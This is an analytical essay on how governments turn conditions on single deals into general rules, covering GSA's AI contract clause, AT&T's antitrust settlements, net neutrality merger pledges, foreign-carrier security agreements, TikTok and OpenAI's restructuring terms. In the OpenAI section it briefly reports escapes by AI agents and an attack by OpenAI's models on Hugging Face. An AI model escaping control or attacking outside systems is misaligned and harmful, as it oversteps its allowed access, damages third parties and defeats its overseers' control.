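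The law firm Baker Botts described the draft as turning the demand made of Anthropic into a standard term for every AI vendor. The draft did not require companies to retrain their models, so the firm thought the draft targeted filters, instructions and restrictions on use. The firm also noted that the draft could conflict with its own requirement for truthful answers. If a vendor makes a model decline questions it cannot answer reliably, removing that refusal could produce more false answers.

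The revised draft of 17 June omitted both provisions. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the replacement, which limited the licence to the contract's purposes and scope of work. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could no longer cite the clause as permission to use the chatbot for law enforcement.

The June draft softened some of the March draft's terms but tightened others. The March draft asked vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the administration's principles on unbiased AI, while the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The June draft also extended the clause from one family of GSA contracts to all GSA contracts, but exempted products in which AI was only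 incidental.

The final version took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. It will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Officials can also add it to existing contracts. Will's detailed account of the changes since June does not mention a return of the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals, so the narrower licence probably survived.

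Other government powers remain or have grown:

- The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed this only until the vendor fixed a performance problem.
- It can test models for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".
- The clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

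If the narrower licence survived, a vendor's limits on use can still apply where they do not conflict with the clause or the rest of the contract. The government can stop using a product it dislikes, but the clause no longer entitles it to demand that the vendor permit every lawful use.

### Why public comment changed the civilian clause

GSA made these changes after substantial industry pushback against the March draft, reported in Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence. Over the summer, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still criticised the revised draft because it might exclude open-source AI, and also objected to its unbiased AI principles, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

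The final clause largely removed those principles and required only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. An executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles, and vendors must still provide related documents on request. The clearest sign of a commenter's influence is a new definition of the information that the government's use of AI could reveal. It closely resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at a GSA hearing in July, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

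Pentagon officials wrote their policy as an internal instruction, so vendors saw it in separate negotiations. GSA published its wording before using it, which let companies and civil liberties groups object to the same text at the same time. GSA's draft also affected many more businesses. A firm that used AI to prepare reports for an agency could have been responsible for the policies of a developer it had never dealt with. At the Pentagon, OpenAI got a contract soon after Anthropic refused the term, so competitors had less reason to oppose it together.

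Public comment may be only part of the explanation. On 26 March, three weeks after the first draft appeared, the California court temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. GSA was one of the agencies that had cut off the company, and its lawyers may have become more cautious about a clause so closely related to the dispute. GSA also needs commercial vendors to keep selling through its contracts, which gave it a reason to compromise even without formal comments. In its June notice, GSA (2026) asked for feedback before deciding whether to use a deviation, a formal rulemaking or both, so it had not committed to any wording.

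### OneGov and dependence on free tools

Price can also influence which companies' terms become familiar across government. Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates discounts for the whole federal government. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI would offer each agency ChatGPT for $1 for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google priced its Gemini package at 47 cents per agency. The programme has since expanded beyond the largest developers. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports that a Maryland company will discount software licences and pilots until 30 September 2028.

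Low introductory prices save money at first, but they may make it expensive to switch suppliers later. Suppose an agency with 10,000 users pays $1 for the first year. At renewal, the vendor asks for $200 per user, or $2 million a year, while a rival offers a similar product for $150 per user. Switching would save $500,000 a year but cost $1 million in retraining and new software connections. Recovering that cost would take two years, so an official with a one-year budget might stay with the more expensive product.

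The ban on Anthropic gives some evidence of how dependent agencies had become on the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The health department told employees to identify their dependencies and possible alternatives. GSA could suspend Anthropic's models on its shared platform, USAi, without closing the platform. These responses suggest that, about six months after the $1 offer, several civilian offices could stop using one vendor quickly. They do not show that the change was cheap, because agencies were under a presidential order to make it whatever the cost.

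The military had much more trouble giving up Claude. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, and commanders reportedly relied on Claude during operations in Iran. The military used Claude through Palantir's system, not a $1 subscription, so its dependence probably came from building the model into its operations. A low introductory price is most likely to create lock-in if it encourages a civilian agency to build a model into its own operations.

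GSA's March draft tried to limit agencies' dependence on one supplier by requiring open data formats and tools for exporting government records to another system. Such tools help an agency keep its documents and past conversations when it changes supplier. They do less for employees who have learned to work with one model, or for software designed around that model's behaviour. Renewal prices will be better evidence of dependence than the number of people who accepted an almost free product.

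## How settlements with one telephone company shaped an industry for eighty years

The US government's three main antitrust settlements with the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) span more than eighty years. AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, which came to include local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs.

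| Settlement | Form | Who could change it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsbury Commitment, 1913 | A letter to the attorney general | The attorney general, by not objecting | An Act of Congress in 1921 |
| 1956 decree | Consent decree | A federal court in New Jersey | A new decree in 1982 |
| 1982 decree | Consent decree | A federal judge in Washington | An Act of Congress in 1996 |

### The letter of December 1913

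Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. By 1907 they operated 51 per cent of local telephone businesses (Thierer 1994, *Unnatural Monopoly*). Bell and its rivals usually refused to connect their networks, so a shop in a divided city might pay for two telephones to reach all its customers. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted one national system, and he bought independent companies and a controlling stake in Western Union, the leading telegraph company.

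By late 1913 AT&T faced a federal antitrust suit in the Pacific Northwest, a warning that its planned purchases in Ohio would be illegal, and calls for the government to take over long-distance lines. On 19 December its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, lists three promises in the letter:

1. AT&T would sell its controlling stake in Western Union.
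2. It would connect independent exchanges (local switchboards and their lines) to its long-distance network, on certain conditions.
3. It would stop buying competing independent exchanges.

President Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, welcomed AT&T's offer to adjust its business "to the conditions of competition". AT&T did sell Western Union, but its second promise, to connect calls from independent companies, was much weaker than it sounded. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, while about 95 per cent of calls went shorter distances. An independent company had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. State regulators who ordered such connections usually set the extra fee at a third to a half of that. Calls could go only from the independent's customers to Bell's.

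Independent companies called these terms "absurd" and "insane", though most expected to negotiate better ones later. Burt Hubbell, who ran a large independent company in Buffalo, New York, tried to do so in October 1914. AT&T refused to allow calls in both directions, and Hubbell complained to the Justice Department without success. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent company used the arrangement.

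The letter did not require Bell to connect with a rival in the same town. It also left AT&T in control of Western Electric, which supplied Bell's local companies. The government's next big antitrust suit centred on that relationship.

### A stricter decree in the Pacific Northwest

Three months after the letter, AT&T settled the Pacific Northwest suit, *The United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, through a consent decree in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon. The judge ordered Bell companies to connect named rivals at rates substantially similar to those Bell's own customers paid. In Seattle, Bell's operators had to send each long-distance call through the company the caller chose, and the rival companies could station an employee to listen in and check that they did.

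The decree also set out how to reopen one of its terms. Bell had gained control of a rival exchange in Spokane, Washington, and had six months to sell it. If the city or a state authority decided within three months that a single exchange would be better, Bell could ask the judge for permission to merge the two, on condition that it connect the merged exchange to a competing long-distance company. That company could reach about 7,000 Spokane telephones through the rival exchange and would have reached more than 28,000 after a merger. Residents would no longer have had a choice of local company, but more of them could have chosen between long-distance companies.

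### How the promise not to buy rivals gave way

Kingsbury's letter contained no such procedure. When AT&T sent it, Bell competed with an independent exchange in 1,234 communities. The letter's promise stopped many planned purchases, but local companies and officials soon began asking the attorney general to permit mergers. The Justice Department told them it would not object to widely supported deals if Bell and the independents swapped territories so that Bell's share of the nation's telephones did not grow.

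In western New York, for example, Bell took over Buffalo, where it had nearly three times as many subscribers as its rival, and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Each side kept roughly as many telephones as before, but customers in all three cities lost their choice of company. Before applying for a waiver, Bell secured local support, often through a petition or referendum.

Local supporters of a single telephone network did not always want a single owner. In Los Angeles, two companies of similar size divided the market. The city's engineer reported in 1914 that a centre to switch calls between them would cost about $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, and he recommended a merger instead. But voters chose by 63,194 to 14,921 in June 1915 to require the companies to connect their networks. The city then refused to renew Bell's franchise without a merger, and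 a single Bell-owned company began operating in May 1917.

The federal government ran the telephone system from August 1918 to August 1919. According to Thierer, AT&T received about $42 million of the $50 million in rate increases that officials approved in that period. After the war, about 1,000 places still had competing exchanges. The attorney general could choose not to enforce a promise made in a letter, but the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute, also restricted mergers. Bell and the independents therefore went to Congress together.

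The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let competing telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal telephone regulator. The commission approved 271 of AT&T's 274 purchase requests between 1921 and 1934. Congress had written into law the exception to Kingsbury's promise that the Justice Department had been granting informally, rather than the promise itself. The act also went further than the department's waivers, since AT&T no longer had to give up telephones in exchange for those it gained.

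The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate telephone service. Many later writers credit the act with the policy of affordable telephones for everyone. Mueller disputes this, arguing that "universal service" originally meant a single network on which all users could call each other, and that it has meant affordable service for everyone only since about 1975. By 1934 the one-network policy was already established, and the FCC began regulating an industry with almost no local competition.

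### Whether the letter created the monopoly

The usual account gives the letter a much larger role. In a typical version, the Benton Institute's *This 100-year-old deal birthed the modern phone system* (2013) says the letter "gave rise to the country's last and most powerful monopoly". Thierer partly agrees, arguing that the government's reading of the letter rewarded companies for trading local monopolies, but mainly blames the monopoly on state regulation, wartime federal control and uniform rates. Mueller calls the letter "a brief pause on the road to regulated monopoly".

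The dates support Mueller, because state officials were already acting to limit local competition before Kingsbury wrote the letter. In 1911, Ohio officials met Bell to discuss ending it, and in 1912, regulators in Nebraska and Michigan helped to arrange mergers. Ohio's commission also kept new companies out. It refused one that applied to serve the village of New Washington at lower rates, with the village government's support, because another company was already there.

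Customers pushed in the same direction. Hubbell's Buffalo company installed automatic switching and advertised its lower rates, but it kept losing subscribers to Bell's larger network. In Jamestown, where the independent exchange was larger, Bell was losing ground. Much of Mueller's evidence comes from AT&T's archives, which may overstate how much the public wanted mergers, and the Los Angeles vote suggests many people would have preferred two connected companies. But Bell's power alone doesn't easily explain why Bell was losing ground in Jamestown.

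Thierer suggests that competition might have continued if the government had not pressed AT&T into the commitment. But something else, perhaps a successful antitrust case, would have had to stop AT&T from buying its rivals, as it was doing until December 1913. The letter probably did the most damage by ending the immediate threat of such a case. Officials then judged mergers by Bell's national share of telephones, which did not show whether a customer in Buffalo still had a choice of telephone company.

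### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in January 1949. It wanted the company to give up Western Electric, which made over 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment, and to split that business into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents for reasonable fees.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, describe how the Defense Department intervened on AT&T's behalf because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. The case stopped during the Korean War. The attorney general later invited AT&T to propose concessions "with no real injury" to itself, and AT&T's list of June 1954 became the basis for a settlement. A federal court in New Jersey approved it in January 1956 after a brief hearing. Under the decree:

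- AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge, which was 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force. Three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it were excluded.
- It could charge reasonable fees for later patents, but had to license them to anyone who applied.
- It had to stay out of every business except regulated telecommunications. It therefore had to sell Westrex, which made sound-recording equipment for films, as the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported.

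AT&T kept Western Electric. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit and ineffective" for the purposes of antitrust law.

### What the free patents did for invention

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the free licences led to more invention. They counted citations, because a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They used Bell patents published before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents from other owners by year, technology and number of citations up to 1949.

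Other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate until 1954. Citations to Bell's patents then moved ahead, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. From 1955 to 1960, Watzinger and colleagues estimate, each Bell patent would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies without the decree. It received 0.02 more:

0.02 / 0.115 = 17 per cent

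Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. Small companies had probably found it harder to get a licence before, because Bell preferred to trade patents and newcomers had few to offer.

The increase began a year before the decree, which would normally cast doubt on the result, but companies may already have expected the decree. AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, and newspapers were reporting on the talks by May 1955. That year Bell began to delay its pending patents, apparently so that they would be issued after the cut-off date and earn fees.

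General interest in Bell's technology could also have raised citations. To check this, the researchers looked at the three companies excluded from the free licences and a fourth that already shared patents with Bell. These companies had no new reason to use Bell's patents, and their citations of those patents did not rise.

The estimate has other limits. Citations do not show whether anyone made a useful product, and patent examiners add some of them. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports that the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion, an upper limit that assumes nobody would have made these inventions without the decree. The decree also barred Bell from other industries at the same time as it released the patents, so some newcomers may have invested because they no longer feared competition from Bell. The study cannot fully separate that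 effect from the effect of free licences.

### How the same decree protected a monopoly

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) likewise find a lasting increase in innovation only outside that industry.

This is probably because a patent licence lets a company make a product but does not supply customers. About 58 per cent of the free patents were mainly useful in other industries. A company that used one to make measuring instruments could sell them to any factory, but one that made telephones had few potential customers. Bell's local companies controlled 85 per cent of local telephone facilities, bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

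Similarly, the limit on Bell's business left new electronics companies free of a powerful rival but gave Bell more reason to defend the one market where it could still do business. Bell also moved its research towards telecommunications. The government could have opened that market to competitors by separating Western Electric from the local companies, as it had originally asked, or by making those companies buy equipment from other manufacturers.

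The comparison assumes that free patents would otherwise have helped every industry about equally. The researchers could not test this directly, but they found no sign that telecommunications had run out of things to invent.

The decree became awkward as telephones and computers converged. The FCC decided to let AT&T sell telephones and more advanced services outside normal rate regulation, through a separate subsidiary, but the 25-year-old decree still confined AT&T to regulated business. The FCC's decision was therefore not enough, and AT&T had to return to the New Jersey court with a motion in the 1949 case, as described in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (Biunno, 1981). The judge ruled in September 1981 that the decree allowed the new services, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph*.

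### The decree that broke up the company

By then the government was already trying to replace that settlement. In November 1974 the Justice Department had accused AT&T of using its monopoly to hold back competitors. The department wanted to break up AT&T so that the company could not use monopoly income to subsidise services that faced competition, as the Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (1984) explains.

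The two sides settled in January 1982, partway through the trial. They wrote the settlement as a change to the 1956 decree and moved it to the Washington court of Judge Harold Greene, who was hearing the 1974 case. The parties had controlled the wording in 1956, but this time Greene reviewed it under the Tunney Act, a law on antitrust settlements, and demanded amendments. When the Justice Department asked him to reconsider one of them, he refused, according to the Online Archive of California. Both sides accepted the amended text on 24 August.

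AT&T gave up its local companies on 1 January 1984, and they became seven regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and the 1956 limits on its business ended. The regional companies faced their own limits, including a ban on most long-distance service. They controlled the lines into homes and offices, which every long-distance company needed, and could have used them to favour their own long-distance service.

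This time the settlement separated control of local customers from the businesses that depended on reaching them. But someone had to decide when the separation was no longer necessary, and for twelve years that was mainly Greene. A company that wanted a change had to ask the court, and the Justice Department and rivals could oppose the request. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Western Electric Company, Inc., et al. and Bell Atlantic Corporation* lists several such filings from spring 1995, including the department's response to a request from BellSouth, a regional company, to remove an entire section of the decree.

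### From a judge's decree to an Act of Congress

Before Greene approved the settlement, a 1982 House bill had already built on its proposed terms, according to Geller's *The New Telecommunications Act as a Regulatory Framework*. That makes the settlement a practical precedent, although legislators took another fourteen years to agree on a replacement. The House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* recommended a bill to supersede the decree, and the committee backed another in 1994.

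The U.S. Senate's *Communications Act of 1994* (1994) would have let regional companies offer long-distance service once the FCC judged that they had opened their local networks. The bill died in September 1994, but the Telecommunications Act of 1996 adopted the same bargain.

The 1996 Act kept the decree's main concern, that a company with a local monopoly could use that monopoly to win the long-distance market. It replaced a ban that a judge could lift with a test that the FCC would apply. The act also required local companies to connect with direct competitors and lease them parts of their networks, neither of which Kingsbury's letter had offered to rivals in the same town. Because the duty to connect applied to the whole industry, a newcomer no longer needed to be named in a settlement, as the companies in the 1914 decree had been.

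Judge Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ended the decree in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc* (1996), effective 8 February, the day the act became law. From then on, a regional company that wanted to enter the long-distance market had to satisfy the FCC, and one that objected to the test itself had to persuade Congress to change it.

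## How conditions on one approval become general requirements

After 1996, a regional telephone company that wanted to sell long-distance service had to show the FCC that it met a statutory test. Officials have far more discretion over other approvals. When a merger transfers telecommunications licences, for example, the FCC asks whether the transfer serves the public interest, and it can make its approval depend on promises that no statute requires.

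Companies usually agree to a condition because a delay would cost them more. Suppose a merger would save two companies $50 million a month, and a condition would cost them $200 million in total. Spending a year in court would cost them $600 million in lost savings, so accepting the condition is cheaper even if they are certain to win. The next applicant can read the published conditions and offer something similar at the start to avoid the wait. An agency can therefore create a requirement that applicants expect without writing a rule or showing that it has the power to write one. However, the requirement applies only to companies that need an approval, and it often expires.

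### Net neutrality conditions on two mergers

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2005 the FCC published four non-binding principles, including that customers should be able to reach any lawful content they chose. Efforts to pass a stricter law then failed in Congress, where opponents saw no pattern of problems that justified regulation, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

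The FCC could also act when companies merged. In 2005 SBC bought AT&T and took its name. Verizon bought the long-distance company MCI. Both buyers promised to uphold loose neutrality principles until 2007 (Svensson, 2006).

The new AT&T then applied to buy BellSouth, and two Democratic commissioners withheld their approval. On 28 December 2006 the company offered more commitments "in order to break the impasse", according to InformationWeek's *AT&T Merger Contains First Net Neutrality Guidelines*. The commissioners approved the merger the next day.

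AT&T promised not to sell any service that "privileges, degrades or prioritizes any packet" (a small unit of data) on its wired broadband network because of its source, ownership or destination. For example, AT&T could not charge a video site to deliver its videos faster than those of rival sites. The advocacy group Free Press, in *Net Neutrality Saved in AT&T Merger*, argued that the pledge proved net neutrality could be defined. But the pledge did not cover AT&T's own television service, and it would end after two years, or sooner if Congress passed a law.

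In the Los Angeles Times' *FCC clears AT&T merger*, one supporter of the terms, the legal scholar Tim Wu, predicted that they would "set the rules of the game going forward", and another, an Amazon executive, hoped that Congress or the FCC would apply them to every provider. But AT&T's pledge expired at the end of 2008, two years before the FCC adopted general rules.

| Arrangement | Who had to comply | Main requirement | What happened to it |
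|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T–BellSouth, December 2006 | AT&T | No priority or slowing by source, ownership or destination | Expired after two years |
| FCC rules, December 2010 | Broadband providers | Disclosure, no blocking and, on wired networks, no unreasonable discrimination | A court struck down all but the disclosure rule in 2014 |
| Comcast–NBCUniversal, January 2011 | Comcast | Follow the 2010 rules, even if a court struck them down | Expired after seven years |
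| FCC rules, 2015 | Broadband providers | No blocking, slowing or paid priority | The FCC voted to repeal them in 2017 |
| FCC rules, 2024 | Broadband providers | Much the same as in 2015 | A court struck them down in January 2025 |

The December 2010 rules were less strict than AT&T's pledge. They did not ban paid priority outright, although the FCC said it would probably count as unreasonable discrimination. The FCC's *Preserving the Open Internet* (2011) bases the rules on "broadly accepted Internet norms, as well as our own prior decisions". Those decisions could include the merger conditions, but they could also include a 2008 order against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing traffic. The Congressional Research Service (2013) explains that a court had overturned that order in April 2010 and put the FCC's authority over network management in doubt.

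Four weeks after adopting the rules, the FCC let Comcast, the country's largest cable company, take control of the media company NBCUniversal. As a condition, Comcast had to observe net neutrality for seven years, whatever the courts decided about the rules. Next TV's *What Next?* described the condition as an insurance policy for the FCC and reported that Comcast had urged reluctant Republican commissioners to vote for it. Comcast's settlement with the Justice Department contained a similar promise, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC and DOJ Allow the Comcast-NBCU Joint Venture to Proceed with Conditions* (2011).

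In January 2014, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's rules on blocking and discrimination. Comcast was still bound by the conditions of its approval, while its competitors were free to discriminate until the 2015 rules took effect.

Comcast's condition came after the 2010 rules and copied them, so it cannot have inspired them. AT&T's pledge came first, and its limit on priority resembles the 2015 ban more than anything in the 2010 rules. It also gave the FCC workable wording that a large provider had accepted. But both the pledge and the rules developed from the 2005 principles, and by 2015 the FCC was also responding to its defeat in court, millions of public comments and President Obama's call for the strongest possible rules. The pledge probably made general rules easier to defend, but it is unlikely to have caused them.

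None of this secured a lasting federal rule. After the repeal, Comcast told customers that it still had no plans to sell priority and that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce its public commitments. That protection depends on the company continuing to make the promise. The FCC brought back general rules in 2024, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck them down on 2 January 2025. The Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025) quotes the court's holding that broadband providers offer only an "information service" under the Communications Act, so the FCC "lacks the statutory authority" to impose its neutrality policies on them as telecommunications services.

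The Sixth Circuit's decision leaves the FCC without a general role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Comcast's merger condition lasted seven years partly because the company wanted the merger and had little reason to challenge it. The general rules applied to companies that had received nothing in return, and their trade groups sued.

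### Security agreements with foreign-owned carriers

Telephone and undersea cable companies need FCC licences for international services. From the 1990s, the FCC consulted the Justice and Defense departments and the FBI about applicants with substantial foreign ownership. The Department of Homeland Security joined later. People in the industry called this informal group Team Telecom. It could ask the FCC to hold an application until the company signed a security agreement, and the FCC then made compliance a condition of the licence. The reviews had no fixed deadline, which gave applicants a strong reason to accept what the agencies proposed.

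In 2003 a state-owned Singapore company was buying control of Global Crossing, a bankrupt operator whose fibre-optic network connected 27 countries. The agencies agreed to the purchase on terms that included:

- A network operations centre in the United States, which officials could visit at 30 minutes' notice.
- Screened US citizens to handle surveillance requests, often without telling the company's executives.
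- American citizens with security clearances in half the seats on the board of a new US subsidiary.

The *Washington Post* reported in 2013 that the agreement had become a model for other deals over the following decade. Smaller applicants often signed a shorter letter of assurances instead. Many of these documents were in the FCC's public files, so a foreign investor's lawyers could estimate what the agencies would want before the investor made an offer.

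Executive Order 13913, which President Trump signed on 4 April 2020, turned the informal group into a committee led by the attorney general. The committee normally has 120 days for a first review, starting once the applicant has given complete answers, and can take another 90 days if "standard mitigation measures" cannot deal with the risk. By 2020, then, the agencies had negotiated so many agreements that the order could refer to standard terms.

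The FCC wrote these deadlines into its rules in 2020 and adopted a standard set of questions in 2021 on topics such as ownership, network operations and access to customers' data. It also required applicants to certify at the start that they would comply with lawful surveillance requests and keep a contact in the United States. Some commitments that companies had negotiated individually therefore became part of the application. The detailed security measures remain negotiable because a cable operator and a company that resells phone minutes present different risks.

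The FCC could also cite broken assurances as a reason to remove a company. China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, signed a letter of assurances in 2007. In October 2021 the FCC revoked its authority to provide US telephone services, partly because the company had wilfully broken two of the letter's five provisions. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

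The breach was only one reason for the revocation, and probably not the main one. The FCC also found that the Chinese government could control the company and that further promises would not remove the risk. The company's ownership was already known in 2007, when the agencies accepted the letter. The biggest change since then was in officials' view of China and of how far they could trust such promises. The letter had not guaranteed the company a permanent place in the market, and it made revocation easier to justify.

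### Why Project Texas did not settle TikTok's future

TikTok offered the US government a far more detailed arrangement than the one in China Telecom's letter. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, was negotiating with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that can block foreign purchases or ask the president to undo them. Under the plan, which TikTok called Project Texas, a separate US subsidiary would control Americans' data, and the government could veto its directors. The US software company Oracle would store the data and inspect the app's code. The government could order TikTok to suspend its US service if the company broke certain terms.

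TikTok submitted a draft agreement of about 90 pages in August 2022 and said it had spent more than $2 billion carrying out the plan. The US government never signed it. Officials doubted that they could detect violations, partly because the software had about two billion lines of code and Oracle expected a review to take three years. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a US ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

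Global Crossing's new owners had accepted terms that officials could check by visiting a building and screening its staff, but much of Project Texas depended on software that TikTok changed constantly. Because the proposal concerned one unusually prominent company, Congress also had a reason to decide the matter itself instead of leaving it to the agencies. After President Trump repeatedly delayed the ban, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's US data and security operations in January 2026. Oracle kept a security role similar to the one in the rejected plan, but the deal also brought the change of ownership that Project Texas was meant to avoid.

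### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across a wide range of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, have a duty to protect charitable assets and could have sued to stop the plan.

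After they intervened, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, that would remain under the nonprofit's control. The two officials agreed not to object in October 2025, subject to conditions. Delaware's appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's in a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main terms are:

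- On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
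- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year.

The attorneys general used their power over charities to obtain safety terms that would have been hard to impose on the industry. A month earlier, California had enacted SB 53, which does not require companies to withhold a dangerous model. The memorandum protects a committee's power to withhold such a model, though it also creates no duty to do so.

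The document goes further than the UK's memoranda with AI developers, which only state intentions. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes under it, and it ends only if both parties agree in writing. Both attorneys general kept the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Users, employees and competitors are not parties, so they would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or weakens its own rights over the company. This gives the state's attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the decision.

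The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, reports this but questions whether part-time directors can supervise the company. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired staff for that work, and could not establish whether the committee already knew about earlier escapes by AI agents when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

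OpenAI has met at least the term on directors. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board only, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical review. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors, all except Christiano and Kolter, still served on both boards.

The Hugging Face attack led Delaware and California to investigate OpenAI, whose restructuring both states had approved. Delaware subpoenaed the company, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. California sued on 16 November. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, Barmann (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

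California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to other companies. These laws let the state seek civil penalties, but the memorandum sets none. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about incidents. The memorandum entitles the attorney general to regular meetings and timely information about the company's operations, but if the accusation is true, those terms did not get the state the incident details it wanted. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

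No other AI developer is known to have accepted the same conditions. Most of OpenAI's competitors are not controlled by a charity, so attorneys general have no comparable approval to withhold from them. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 also calls for a board committee, but there is no sign that the drafters took the idea from OpenAI's terms.

The memorandum is more likely to influence the next large nonprofit that wants to become a business. OpenAI's nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the business, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Officials reviewing another conversion could cite that share as well as the terms on control.

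### Conditions that have little to do with the approval

An agency that can delay a valuable deal can also ask for things that have nothing to do with it. In 2006 the Heritage Foundation's *AT&T-BellSouth Merger* accused the FCC of holding the merger "hostage" until AT&T accepted 19 pages of conditions, including a promise to bring jobs back to the United States as well as the pledge on neutrality. OpenAI also agreed with California to keep the headquarters of its nonprofit and its company in the state, subject to the directors' legal duties. That term helps California's economy but does little to protect a charity meant to benefit all of humanity.

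Verizon's $20 billion purchase of the broadband company Frontier is a clearer example. In May 2025 Verizon wrote to the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, that it would end its diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The FCC approved the purchase the next day. The FCC also cited Verizon's plans to extend fibre to at least a million homes a year, which, unlike its employment policies, depended directly on the companies' networks.

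Carr argued that such programmes could amount to unlawful discrimination and that the FCC had to protect the public interest. But employment law already prohibits discrimination whether or not a company is buying another. If officials believed Verizon's programmes were illegal, they could have tried to prove it in court, where the company could have defended itself without putting a $20 billion deal at risk.

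Other applicants soon offered the same concession. T-Mobile announced the end of its diversity programmes in July 2025, while it was seeking approval to buy most of the mobile operator UScellular. That month, the media company Skydance promised that Paramount, the owner of CBS, would have no such programmes if the FCC let Skydance acquire it. AT&T made a similar announcement in December, while its purchase of radio spectrum was pending. Carr had publicly advised companies to end these programmes before seeking approval, so applicants did not have to infer his expectations from Verizon's letter. Many companies with nothing before the FCC also cut diversity programmes that year, so it is harder to say how much the merger reviews contributed. But the timing of the letters suggests that these applicants acted at least partly to win approval.

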